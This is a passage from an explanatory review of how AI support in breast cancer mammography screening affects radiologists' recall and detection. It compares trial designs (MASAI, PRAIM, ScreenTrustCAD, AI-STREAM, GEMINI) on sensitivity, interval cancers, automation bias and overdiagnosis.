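The researchers attribute the difference between the original screening and the unaided reading to prevalence. They think the radiologists gradually noticed how many of the women had cancer and lowered their threshold for recall without realising it. Other differences probably contributed. The study radiologists were not the original readers, had no earlier mammograms or patient histories, and knew their recalls would not affect anyone.

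The second comparison is cleaner because the same radiologists read the same mammograms. With AI, they recalled 71 fewer healthy women and found 23 fewer cancers, a relative fall of 7% in sensitivity. They found 16 cancers that they had missed without AI but missed 39 that they had found without it. Detection fell more for invasive cancers up to 15 mm (from 134 to 119) than for larger ones (from 134 to 128).

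On its own, the AI had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, at an operating point set for ordinary screening. With its support, the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity moved closer to those figures. In the individual readings before consensus, they changed 168 decisions from recall to clear and only six from clear to recall. Of the 168 women they cleared, 57 had cancer. Almost all of the changes (161) were to findings the radiologists had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, and they hardly ever dismissed one they had rated 5.

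Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the first, the reader's threshold moves towards the AI's operating point, so one type of error becomes less common and the other more common. In the second, the reader follows bad advice and makes more errors of both types. Their results fit the first kind. The researchers suggest that a service could use this shift to reduce differences between readers, because their thresholds would all move towards the same point.

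Whether fewer false alarms justify more missed cancers depends on how many false alarms the readers start with. These radiologists were recalling a third of the healthy women, so they had many false alarms to remove. The original screening had a specificity of 98%, which leaves almost no room for a similar gain. Double reading did not prevent the additional missed cancers, perhaps because both readers and the consensus pair saw the same AI output.

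Reading time fell by 38% with AI. The radiologists timed themselves only from when the images appeared until they decided whether to flag the mammogram, so the figure excludes time spent describing what they found. They also always read with AI second, so practice may have made them faster.

### An extra check after people have finished

In this design, a panel reviews mammograms that human readers cleared but the AI flagged as suspicious. GEMINI withheld the AI's output until the normal reading and any arbitration were over, so AI marks could not influence the original decision. A cancer that the AI misses is no more likely to go undetected than without it, unless readers search less carefully because they expect the AI to check their work.

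The panel sees only women whom colleagues have already cleared, and very few of them have cancer. Both facts give the panel reason to doubt a flag, just as the Stockholm panel doubted flags from the AI alone. On its own, the check only adds work to the normal reading, but GEMINI modelled it together with "triage negatives", which reduces the number of human readings.

Some studies call the software a third reader. When both radiologists have cleared a woman, as with the AI-only flags in ScreenTrustCAD, a third reader is the same as an extra check. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a French study that used AI to recheck mammograms that readers had classed as normal or benign.

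### Clearance without human reading

The AI can clear every mammogram that scores below a low threshold and leave the rest for people to read. If the mammogram of a woman with cancer scores below the threshold, nobody can correct the mistake at that screening. The cancer is then found when she develops symptoms or attends a later round.

*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) gives a formula for the share of women cleared this way. If *p* is the share of women with cancer:

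share cleared = (1 − *p*) × AI specificity + *p* × (1 − AI sensitivity)

Suppose that six women per 1,000 have cancer and that, at the clearance threshold, the AI has a specificity of 60% and a sensitivity of 98%. Among 10,000 women, it would clear about 5,965 (59.7%), including one with cancer. The share cleared is almost the same as the specificity because cancer is so rare. The remaining list would contain nearly 15 cancers per 1,000 women rather than six, so the readers' threshold could shift here too.

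The number of additional cancers missed through AI clearance also depends on how much the AI's errors overlap with the readers' errors. Clearing a woman with cancer changes the result only if the readers would have recalled her, so clearance does less harm when the AI and the readers miss the same cancers. The same overlap makes AI less useful as a second reader, because its benefit there comes from finding cancers that people miss. An AI could therefore suit one of these roles better than the other, even with the same overall sensitivity.

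*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes a German approach called decision referral, which adds a second threshold for the highest scores. The AI clears mammograms it confidently scores as normal, refers uncertain ones to the radiologist, and uses the highest scores as a safety net against missed cancers. If the highest scores lead to automatic recall, as in some simulations, nobody can catch a false alarm until the woman returns for more tests.

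### Comparing the designs across studies

In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) combined 13 studies covering about 1.03 million examinations. They grouped the designs into three families and compared each with the usual reading. A ratio of 1 means no change, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Family of designs | Studies | Cancer detection ratio | Recall ratio |
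|---|---|---|---|
| Marks during reading | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |
| Independent second reader | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Triage, including clearance | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |

Triage looks best for recalls, and it reduced initial human readings by between 19% and 63%. But in most of the triage studies, researchers chose thresholds to preserve the programme's existing sensitivity, so cancer detection stayed stable partly because of that choice. The triage studies also include both MASAI, in which people read every mammogram, and simulations in which the AI cleared many mammograms alone.

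The second-reader studies varied much more. In most, initial readings fell by half, but the change in arbitrations ranged from a 21% fall to a rise of about 300%. One simulation left out arbitration and counted a recall whenever either the AI or the radiologist flagged a woman. Its recall rate rose from 13.4% to 25.5%, the highest the combination could have produced. The apparent gain in detection from marks comes from two before-and-after studies, one Spanish and one American, and is too uncertain to show that marks work better than the other designs.

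Nine of the 13 studies were simulations on past mammograms. They reused or modelled decisions that people had made without AI, so they could not show whether readers become less suspicious when they read a low-risk list, or miss a cancer because the AI did not mark it. The simulations may therefore make triage look safer, or less effective, than it is when readers know how the AI has sorted their work.

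## What happened when AI sorted mammograms and marked findings for radiologists?

Several services have now used AI in live screening, with radiologists who could see its output and act on it. The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomised trial that compared AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading, then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers.

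### How MASAI worked

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 106,106 women attended screening at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Only 172 declined to take part. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. The two groups totalled 105,934 women, with a median age of about 54.

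In the AI group, Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the examination and whether they could see marks on suspicious areas.

| Score | Risk | Radiologists | Marks available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Low | One | No |
| 8–9 | Intermediate | One | Yes |
| 10 | High | Two | Yes |
| Top 1% of scores | Extra high | Two, with instructions to recall unless the finding was an obvious false alarm | Yes |

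The radiologists could see the score from the start, both in their worklist and beside the images. The marks stayed hidden until the radiologists switched them on, which they were instructed to do at the end of the reading. The design therefore kept the marks, but not the score, from influencing their first search of the images.

The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's to read, so they knew whether they were working with AI. Eleven of them read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and all but two had more than five years' experience.

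The table combines these results with the two-year follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
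| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Arbitrations | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Positive predictive value | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

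With AI, radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women in total, with 76 more recalls that found cancer and only 7 more false alarms. The trial did not compare the hours radiologists worked.

Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women the software put in the extra-high group. They either considered the findings in the other 400 or so women obvious false alarms or did not follow the instruction strictly.

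### Why the interval cancer result shows non-inferiority

Finding more cancers at screening would be less valuable if single reading also missed more cancers. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. That rate was 12% lower in the AI group.

The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so AI-supported screening would pass if the data could rule out an interval cancer rate at least 20% higher than with double reading. It passed, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, with the upper end just below 1.20. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Because this range includes no difference, the result does not establish that AI support reduced interval cancers.

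The two groups' interval cancer counts differed by 11. Even if both groups had the same underlying risk, chance would typically separate counts of this size by about 13. If AI does reduce interval cancers by 12%, a trial would need more than five times as many women to distinguish that reduction from chance.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more serious types, but with the same uncertainty. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive interval cancers in the AI group and 89 in the other group. They counted 38 versus 48 tumours that were larger than 20 mm or otherwise more advanced, and 43 versus 59 of the more aggressive molecular subtypes, meaning those other than luminal A, a hormone-sensitive type that usually grows slowly. These comparisons overlap, because a large, aggressive invasive tumour counts in all three.

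Sensitivity was higher with AI than with double reading, by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.031). In the AI group, screening found 338 of the 420 cancers diagnosed at screening or in the next two years (80.5%). Double reading found 262 of 355 (73.8%). Most of the improvement came from the extra cancers found at screening rather than the drop in interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the double-reading group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

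Sensitivity improved consistently with AI across ages and levels of breast density. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are hardest to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

### Sorting, scores or marks?

MASAI changed several things at once. Most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and radiologists saw the risk score, could see the AI's marks on the more suspicious examinations, and had a special instruction for the 1% of examinations with the highest risk. Because the trial had only two groups, it cannot show how much each change contributed. Measuring that would require more groups, such as one whose radiologists saw scores but no marks.

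Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists less inclined to recall women from the low-risk list, where cancer is rare, and more inclined to recall women from the high-risk list. They were trying to make the prevalence effect useful. They wanted the marks to help radiologists notice findings they had overlooked.

Second readers normally find a few cancers that first readers miss, so removing the second reader for more than 90% of women should, by itself, have caused some cancers to be missed. The gain in detection therefore probably came from the scores, the marks or the recall instruction. A service that used the AI only to decide who gets a second reader, and hid everything else from its radiologists, would have no reason to expect to find 29% more cancers.

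The radiologists may also have improved with practice. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that an early analysis of the first 80,000 women found a 20% increase in detection with AI, from 5.1 to 6.1 cancers per 1,000. The totals imply that among the last 26,000 women, the radiologists found about 94 cancers with AI and 58 without it, an increase of around 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had grown used to the AI and trusted it more after seeing what happened to the women they recalled. The larger increase could also be due to chance, because the later part of the trial included few cancers.

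MASAI used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and a group of radiologists who recalled only about 2% of women even without AI. Programmes that recall far more women might get a different balance of benefits. They would have more false alarms to remove, but their radiologists might also more readily act on false alarms from the AI.

### Germany's safety net

Germany's PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI from the German company Vara. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used that viewer, including 152,970 for whom only one did.

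The AI put a "normal" label on the examinations it rated least suspicious, which made up 59% of the AI group, and radiologists could see the label in their worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these mammograms without marks, and an alert showed the suspicious area only if the radiologist judged the mammogram normal.

In the AI group, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough for an alert, but no alert appeared for 1,726 of them because radiologists had already flagged them. Radiologists accepted about half of the alerts that did appear, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of all the cancers found in the AI group. Of these 204 cancers, 142 were invasive.

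The researchers say that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. The true number is probably lower, because each woman had two readers and the other one might have flagged her anyway. This is still PRAIM's most direct evidence that the AI helped, because it compares a radiologist's decisions before and after seeing the alert rather than comparing two groups of women.

The groups are harder to compare because the radiologists' choices affected which examinations ended up in each. Some radiologists read the examinations labelled normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the control group with more of the suspicious mammograms. They switched because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because arbitration was easier when everyone had used the same software.

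The researchers learned of this during the study and changed their analysis plan. For each examination, they estimated how likely it was to be in the AI group, based on which two radiologists read it and whether the AI had labelled it normal. They then gave most weight to examinations that could easily have gone into either group, so examinations read by radiologists who almost always or almost never used AI had little effect on the results.

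| | AI group, unadjusted | Control group, unadjusted | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

In PRAIM, detection was 17.6% higher with AI after adjustment (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall was 2.5% lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Before adjustment, detection was also higher with AI, but the AI group had 16% more recalls than the control group. The adjustment reversed the result for positive predictive value too. PRAIM's evidence that AI does not increase recalls therefore depends on the statistical model.

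The model also treats all examinations without the normal label as alike, though they ranged from slightly unusual to almost certainly cancer. Of these examinations, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group were suspicious enough for an alert, so the AI group may have started with slightly more obvious cancers, unless the adjustment for radiologists removed the imbalance. The researchers tested their method on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, and the estimated effect was 0.8%. That is reassuring, but the margin of error was about ten percentage points in either direction. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

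### Before and after AI in Denmark

Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, introduced AI for all its screening, so researchers could only compare results from before and after the change. The AI assigned about 70% of examinations to a single reader. The other examinations had two readers, who could also see the AI's marks, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

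| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Cancers per 1,000 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Healthy women recalled | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Share of tumours up to 1 cm | 36.6% | 44.9% |

The last two rows come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Reading workload fell by a third.

If readers had only changed how readily they recalled women, the numbers of cancers found and false alarms would have risen or fallen together. In Copenhagen, readers found more cancers with fewer false alarms, so a change in their threshold cannot be the whole explanation. Better information from the AI could explain the improvement, but so could other changes between the two periods, such as different readers, better equipment, or a different mix of women attending. The size of the fall in false alarms is also hard to reconcile with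 MASAI, where sorting and marks left the number almost unchanged. The Danish radiologists had more false alarms to eliminate, which may be part of the reason.

### When only one radiologist reads

In countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI cannot replace a second reading, so its value depends on whether it improves that radiologist's decisions. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 24,543 women at six university hospitals in South Korea. Breast radiologists with more than ten years' experience first recorded a decision without AI, and could not change it afterwards. The AI's scores and marks then appeared automatically, and the radiologists recorded a second decision.

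The researchers also asked general radiologists, who did not specialise in breast imaging, to read the same mammograms in the same way. Their decisions had no effect on the women's care.

| Reader | Cancers found | Women recalled | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast radiologists, without AI | 123 | 1,100 | 4.48% |
| Breast radiologists, with AI | 140 | 1,113 | 4.53% |
| General radiologists, without AI | 95 | 1,548 | 6.31% |
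| General radiologists, with AI | 120 | 1,690 | 6.89% |
| AI alone | 128 | 1,535 | 6.25% |

Breast radiologists found 13.8% more cancers after seeing the AI's output, with almost no change in recalls. General radiologists found 26% more, but they also recalled 117 more women without cancer. Even with AI, the general radiologists found slightly fewer cancers than the breast radiologists found without it.

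General radiologists with AI also recalled more women than the AI did alone but found no more cancers. They must have dismissed at least eight of its correct marks while keeping many false alarms of their own. Breast radiologists found at least 12 cancers that the AI had not flagged and rejected most of its false alarms.

The design makes gains from AI easier to count than losses. If the AI's marks led a breast radiologist to recall a woman with cancer, the clinic's tests would confirm the cancer and the study would count it. If a missing mark led the radiologist to clear a woman with cancer, she might have had no further tests, and the mistake would be discovered only if her cancer was diagnosed another way. The published results cover only about a year after the last woman enrolled. Chang and colleagues plan to count interval cancers after 2026 by linking the women to South Korea's cancer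 registry.

Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, describes a much larger American study published in the July 2026 issue of *Radiology*. It covered 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists who used software from DeepHealth, which employs the lead researcher, Matthew McCabe.

General radiologists' cancer detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000, and their recall rate from 9.06% to 10.40%. That is more than ten extra recalls for every extra cancer detected, compared with about one in MASAI. Positive predictive value still improved, from 3.38% to 3.89%, because so few of the earlier recalls had found cancer. Breast specialists found 4.76 cancers per 1,000 with the software, which was not significantly more than before.

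These figures do not show that the general radiologists became as good as specialists, because breast imaging experts may have found some of the cancers credited to the general radiologists. *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026) describes the two parts of the new workflow. The software marked suspicious areas during the reading. If the radiologist did not recall the woman but the AI rated her mammogram as suspicious, a breast imaging expert reviewed it. Hall reports that Simone Schiaffino and Andrea Cozzi, who wrote the accompanying editorial, questioned how efficient this extra review was.

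The study also compared different periods. A conference summary by McCabe, Louis and colleagues (2025), *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance to the Level*, gives them as September 2021 to May 2022, before the change, and August to December 2022, after it. The researchers adjusted for the women's characteristics, including the time since their last mammogram, but not every difference between the periods can be measured. Radiologists knew that an expert might review their work, which could have changed how readily they recalled women. There were no data on interval cancers. An earlier paper on the same rollout, called ASSURE, reported a 21.6% rise in detection. Because both papers cover the same rollout, they do not independently confirm each other.

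PRISM (Pragmatic Randomized Trial of Artificial Intelligence for Screening Mammography), an American trial, should give a clearer answer. It aims to include about 400,000 mammograms at six medical centres over two years. According to UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), radiologists will read every mammogram and will have Transpara's output for a random half. Most of the mammograms will be tomosynthesis examinations, which MASAI and AI-STREAM did not use.

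The trial avoids the problem that complicated PRAIM. *Screening mammograms with or without AI assistance for breast cancer detection* explains that a computer assigns each examination shortly after the images are taken, so radiologists cannot sort their work by whether AI is available. Each radiologist will read many examinations with AI and many without, so the researchers can also see how individuals change as they gain experience with the AI. They plan to ask radiologists how much they trust it and to look for both over-reliance and under-reliance. As of mid-2026, all six centres were still recruiting and there were no results.

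### Why these results look better than the laboratory experiments

In laboratory experiments, wrong AI advice often led radiologists to make mistakes. Yet in MASAI, radiologists using AI found more cancers, and interval cancers were no more common than without AI. One reason is that the AI is wrong far less often in ordinary screening than it was in those experiments. False reassurance can harm only the few women whose cancers the AI scores too low, while the benefits extend to all the cancers it scores correctly. A programme can therefore benefit overall even if its radiologists are as easily misled as those in the laboratory.

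A good overall result does not rule out automation bias. Some of the 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI group may have been visible on mammograms that a single radiologist cleared because the AI score was low.

PRAIM's published counts offer rare evidence from routine practice on whether a "normal" label falsely reassures radiologists. Among women whose mammograms the AI had labelled normal, screening found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36. False reassurance could explain the shortfall of 16. But radiologists sent about 5% of these women to arbitration in both groups, which does not suggest that the label had stopped them looking. The difference in cancers found is also barely larger than chance would produce, and it is not adjusted for the radiologists' choice of viewer. Even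 if real, the shortfall is far smaller than the 204 cancers diagnosed after an alert.

Experience probably also helped. MASAI's radiologists read large numbers of mammograms and rejected most of the AI's extra-high-risk flags, which kept false alarms down. In AI-STREAM, breast radiologists used the AI's marks to find more cancers without recalling more healthy women, but general radiologists did not manage both. The relevant experience seems to be in reading mammograms, not just years in the profession. The general radiologists in the DeepHealth study had a median of 19 years' experience, compared with 11 for the specialists, but they found fewer cancers without AI.

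When radiologists saw the AI's output may have mattered too. In MASAI, they looked at the images before switching on the marks. In PRAIM, they saw an alert only after deciding that a mammogram was normal, and in AI-STREAM they recorded a decision before seeing the AI's results. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the marks were visible from the start. None of the clinical studies compared different timings, so this explanation is plausible but has not been tested directly.

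A radiologist read every mammogram in all of these programmes, unlike in the Córdoba trial, where AI cleared low-risk examinations. In PRAIM, radiologists found those 20 cancers in mammograms that AI had labelled normal, but they recalled 1,905 women to do so. Good results from MASAI or PRAIM are therefore little guide to what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring mammograms.

### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

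Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or shortened the woman's life. She gains nothing from the diagnosis but may have surgery, radiotherapy or years of medication. Doctors treat nearly all the cancers they find, so they cannot tell which ones were overdiagnosed. Researchers therefore have to look for signs of overdiagnosis in whole groups of women.

MASAI's follow-up gives one such sign. Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. If all of these would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. By the end of the two years, the AI group had 420 diagnosed cancers and the other group had 355, a difference of 65.

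Double reading would probably have found some of those 65 cancers at the next screening round. For those women, AI brought the diagnosis forward by a year or two, which may allow gentler treatment or save a life. Others may be overdiagnosed. Chance could explain part of the gap, though chance alone would produce one this large in only about one in 50 trials. Comparing the groups at the next round would help separate these explanations, because if AI mostly found cancers early, the double-reading group should then have more cancers left to find.

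Overdiagnosis also affects how to interpret the rise in sensitivity. An overdiagnosed cancer found at screening raises the measured sensitivity, and it can never turn up later as an interval cancer. A system that found many harmless cancers would therefore look more sensitive without helping anyone.

The types of cancer found in MASAI are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 21 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS). Twelve of the DCIS cases were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive. None of the increase was in low-grade DCIS, the kind most likely to be harmless. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group.

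The largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the slowest-growing, with 100 cancers in the AI group and 67 in the other group. Radiologists found about the same number of tumours larger than 20 mm in both groups (44 and 48). Most large tumours are visible with or without AI, so this result does not count against it. If earlier detection works, large tumours should become less common at the next screening round.

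PRAIM's results are more worrying. After adjustment, radiologists found one extra cancer per 1,000 women with AI, and more than half of that increase was DCIS. Detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Among invasive cancers, grade 1 tumours became more common and grade 3 tumours less common. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* does not give the grades of the DCIS, so it is unclear how much of the increase was high-grade.

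In AI-STREAM, 11 of the 17 cancers that breast radiologists found only with AI were invasive. The radiologists found no more grade III cancers, or cancers known to have spread to the lymph nodes, with AI than without it. The extra cancers were mostly small and slow-growing. With only 17 of them, that may be chance, but it may also be because experienced radiologists rarely miss the more dangerous tumours that are visible on a mammogram.

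## What happens when AI replaces the second reader or checks mammograms after human reading?

In MASAI, PRAIM and AI-STREAM, radiologists could see the AI's output before they made their final decisions. Other services have hidden the output until the human readers finished, so that the AI's assessment was separate from theirs. The main evidence on replacing a reader in this way comes from ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial. Its panel recalled few of the women whom only the AI had flagged.

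### Four combinations of readers in Stockholm

ScreenTrustCAD covered 55,581 women aged 40 to 74. A mammogram went to the panel if either radiologist or the AI flagged it. Dembrower and colleagues could therefore work out afterwards which mammograms each combination of readers would have sent to the panel, how many of those women the panel had recalled, and how many had cancer.

| Initial readers | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Positive predictive value |
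|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 (7.4%) | 1,629 (2.9%) | 250 | 15.3% |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 (8.9%) | 1,556 (2.8%) | 261 | 16.8% |
| AI alone | 3,162 (5.7%) | 861 (1.5%) | 246 | 28.6% |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 (10.8%) | 1,716 (3.1%) | 269 | 15.7% |

One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval for the ratio 1.00 to 1.09). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 15% fewer cancers, so the combination was clearly non-inferior. It also narrowly met the trial's test for superiority, because the lower end of the interval was just above 1.

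When the AI replaced the second radiologist, it detected 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged and missed eight that only the second radiologist had flagged. The change added 87 recalls and removed 160. More than one in five of the added recalls found cancer, compared with one in 20 of those removed. The AI marked the correct location for all 19 extra cancers, whereas in the London arbitration study many of its flags were in the wrong part of the breast.

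The extra cancers included some larger ones. One radiologist with AI found 81 invasive cancers that were larger than 2 cm or had spread to a lymph node, while two radiologists found 77, but a difference of four could easily be chance.

For every 100,000 women screened, replacing the second reader with AI would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 panel discussions. Even if both radiologists on the panel spent five times as long on a discussion as on a reading, the extra discussions would take only about 16% of the time saved.

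### What changes once the second radiologist has gone

The paired design compares different readers on the same women, so differences between groups of women cannot distort the result. But every woman had three readings, and the panel saw all of them. The results for one radiologist with AI are therefore calculated from decisions that people made under a different system.

The trial differed most clearly from a service with one human reader in what the panel knew. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the trial's panel knew that two colleagues had judged it normal. With one human reader, the panel would know that only one colleague had done so and might be less inclined to clear the woman. Dembrower and colleagues therefore think the trial probably underestimated how many cancers the AI could find.

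The same knowledge may have made the recall rate artificially low. The panel recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and one radiologist with AI produced 4% fewer recalls than two radiologists. If the panel had recalled more than 8.4% of those women, one radiologist with AI would have produced more recalls than two radiologists.

The problem is worse for the AI-alone row. Its 861 recalls came from a panel that had two human opinions on every mammogram as well as the AI's. In a service that dropped both initial readers, the panel would have to judge the AI's flags without those opinions, so the 47% fall in recalls is a poor forecast of what such a service would achieve.

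The two-radiologist row also differs slightly from ordinary practice, because the panel could look at the AI's scores and outlines when it discussed a mammogram that a radiologist had flagged. The AI may have helped the panel decide some of those cases.

The trial also doesn't show how the remaining radiologist would behave. Radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD knew that another person would read each mammogram. A radiologist who is the only initial human reader might search more carefully, or might relax because they expect the software to catch what they miss. The hospital's panels, at least, became stricter after it replaced one of its readers with AI.

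Interval cancers cannot settle the comparison, because women recalled for a cancer that only the second radiologist flagged were then treated. Nobody can observe whether those cancers would have surfaced before the next screen if there had been no second radiologist. MASAI could compare interval cancers because it assigned women to separate groups.

### The cancers gained and the cancers lost

The Stockholm result can be checked against a smaller German study that used different software. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists from a group of ten read each of 15,356 mammograms between August 2023 and February 2024. The Transpara software also scored each one, and a panel reviewed any examination that a radiologist had flagged or that had scored 10 out of 10.

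The two radiologists' flags led to 689 recalls and the detection of 105 cancers. Adding the AI's flags raised the totals to 838 recalls and 115 cancers. That is about 15 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected, compared with fewer than five in Stockholm.

The researchers also calculated that replacing one of the radiologists with AI would have added the ten cancers that only the AI had flagged, but missed four or five that only the replaced radiologist had flagged. That is about two cancers gained for each one lost, as in Stockholm. The study was small, though, so the net gain over two radiologists could be due to chance.

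The cancers gained and lost by using AI may not be equally dangerous. Nine of the ten cancers that only the AI flagged were invasive, and all nine resembled the slow-growing luminal A type. Four were purely lobular, a type people often miss. The AI flagged 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers in the study, while the average radiologist flagged seven. However, the AI missed four of the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, while the average radiologist missed two.

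A difference of two cancers is too small to be evidence that the software is worse at finding triple-negative tumours, and Dembrower and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of cancer that their AI and radiologists detected. The difference is still a reason to check which cancers a service no longer detects when it replaces a reader, as well as how many. If a service detected ten more slow-growing cancers but missed four aggressive ones it would previously have found, its detection rate would rise, but its patients might not benefit.

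### An extra check in Aberdeen

A service that keeps both human readers does not have to make that trade-off. The British GEMINI study tested Mia, software from Kheiron Medical Technologies, as an extra check at the Aberdeen breast screening service from February to October 2023. Some of the researchers worked for Kheiron, but the analysts worked in a secure workspace that the company could not access.

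The analysis included 10,889 of the 17,421 women who attended. Most of the others were missing because a coding error stopped the system from sending 4,992 women's images to the AI. The software could not process another 1,260 examinations, about one in ten of those it received.

Two people read each mammogram, and a third settled any disagreement. None of them could see the AI's output. The system released it only if the AI recommended recall but the final human decision was to clear the woman. Two or three senior readers, from a group of five, then looked at the mammogram again with up to three areas outlined by the AI.

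Because the AI's marks are released only after the first readings, they cannot lead a reader to recall a healthy woman at that stage. More importantly, the absence of a mark cannot falsely reassure readers, as it seems to have done in the experiment by Taib and colleagues.

Releasing the AI's results after human reading also makes the benefit easier to count than it was with PRAIM's alerts. The service had already cleared every woman in the extra review, so without that review it would not have recalled the women found to have cancer.

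The protection is incomplete because readers knew the study was under way. They found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 8.0 in an earlier study at the same centre, and recalled slightly fewer women. The researchers suggest that knowing about the study may have improved the readers' performance, although pandemic delays to screening could also explain the extra cancers.

### What the reviewers did with 1,345 flags

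The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the service had cleared, 12.4% of the women in the analysis. The reviewers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Seven of the cancers were invasive and four were DCIS, of which three were high-grade. For four of the 11 women, a colleague had already decided against recall at arbitration during the normal reading, so the reviewers were sometimes willing to reverse a considered decision.

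A member of the team timed the reviews with a stopwatch.

| Length of review | Mammograms | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 (63%) | 7 (0.8%) | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 (5.3%) | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 (16.7%) | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 (31.3%) | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* interprets these times as a sign that experienced people can dismiss a false alarm almost at a glance. A more worrying explanation is that reviewers who see more than a hundred flags for every cancer learn to dismiss them quickly, including some that deserve a longer look. The rise in recalls with discussion time does not favour either explanation, since a suspicious mammogram naturally takes longer to discuss.

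The reasons for dismissal raise the same doubt. In 53.6% of the dismissed cases, the reviewers said the area had not changed since the last mammogram. That is usually a good reason, and the software had no access to the earlier images. But earlier images may have falsely reassured the London arbitrators about some slow-growing cancers. GEMINI had not yet followed the women long enough to count interval cancers, so nobody knows how many of the 1,290 women whose cases the reviewers dismissed had cancer.

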